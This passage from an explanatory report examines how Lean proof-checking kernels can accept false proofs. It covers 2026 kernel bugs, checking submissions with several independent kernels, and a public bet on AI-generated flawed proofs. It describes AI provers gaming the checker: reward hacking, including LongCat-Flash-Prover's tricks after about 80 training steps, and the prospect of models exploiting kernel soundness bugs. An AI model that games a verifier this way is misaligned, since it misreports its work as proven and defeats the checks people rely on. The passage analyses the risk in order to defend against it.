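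Like any set of tests, the suite can't rule out new kinds of false proof. It also covers only kernels that read exported proofs, not the steps that produce those proofs. The Arena's developer, Joachim Breitner, called it "only one puzzle piece" in a discussion in the Zulip Chat Archive (2026).

Running a second kernel takes little extra processor time. In the Arena's measurements, the official kernel needs about 34 minutes of processor time to check all of Mathlib, while nanoda needs 16 and the fastest entry about one. It is therefore reasonable to check a hostile submission by running Comparator with current versions of at least two independently written kernels. An agent checking its own intermediate lemmas usually needs only an up-to-date Lean and the list of axioms, unless it was trained to maximise the number of proofs Lean accepts.

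### Accidents and incentives

The bugs of 2026 are little cause for alarm, because a confabulated proof step is extremely unlikely to trigger any of them by accident. The Collatz disproof needed a metaprogram that bypassed the front end and a term designed to get past two kernels, while the counter overflow needed billions of references to one object. Lean's developers fixed the worst bugs quickly, and each fix makes it harder to get a false proof accepted. In ordinary use, f for Lean's kernel is probably still very close to zero, far below the rate for any test suite or reviewing model discussed here.

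However, the chance of hitting a kernel bug by accident understates the risk for a prover that is rewarded whenever Lean accepts a proof. A working proof of False solves every problem, whereas special-casing a software test helps with only one task. If a model found such a proof in training, the reward would strongly favour using it again. LongCat-Flash-Prover found easier tricks after only about 80 training steps. If developers block those, kernel bugs may become the easiest exploit left, and the 2026 discoveries show that AI models can help find them. Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, wrote after the Collatz case that "AIs are really good at exploiting soundness bugs in the kernels."

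Even a quick fix protects only the checkers that install it. The system that checked LongCat-Flash-Prover's work ran Lean 4.15, and the `apply?` bug was not fixed until version 4.20. Developers may stay on an old version because a new release can break existing proofs and benchmarks. A prover in training may therefore have months to find a bug that is already public.

So far, the evidence for this danger is indirect. People found the kernel bugs in Lean by looking for them, and the release notes describe OpenAI's work as adversarial testing. DeepSeek-Prover-V2 and LongCat-Flash-Prover used only simpler tricks.

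Two specialists have publicly bet $256 on whether, within a year, someone will post an AI-generated Lean proof of a significant result that passes Comparator but is flawed. For the proof to count, at least two experienced Lean programmers must examine and discuss it and take at least 48 hours to find the flaw. A subtle error in the formal statement would count, as would a bug in Lean, so such a proof would not necessarily mean that a kernel had failed.

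The person betting that it will happen has worked in formal methods and computer security. He argues that reinforcement learning keeps producing models that cheat, and that proof assistants are too attractive a training ground to be an exception. His opponent, who writes Lean metaprograms professionally, also expects more soundness bugs and more attempts to cheat, but doubts that an exploit would stay hidden for two days once experts were suspicious. Most exploits need unusual commands that are easy to search for, and experts can inspect an exported proof without running any of the submitter's code. For example, writing the Collatz proof's malformed declaration as ordinary Lean source produces an error immediately.

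The Collatz disproof, a partial precedent, was online for three days before Gopinathan identified the kernel bug, though reviewers could apparently tell sooner that it relied on a cheat. A false proof of one of an agent's intermediate lemmas would have far fewer readers than a claimed disproof of a famous conjecture, and could go unnoticed for much longer than 48 hours.
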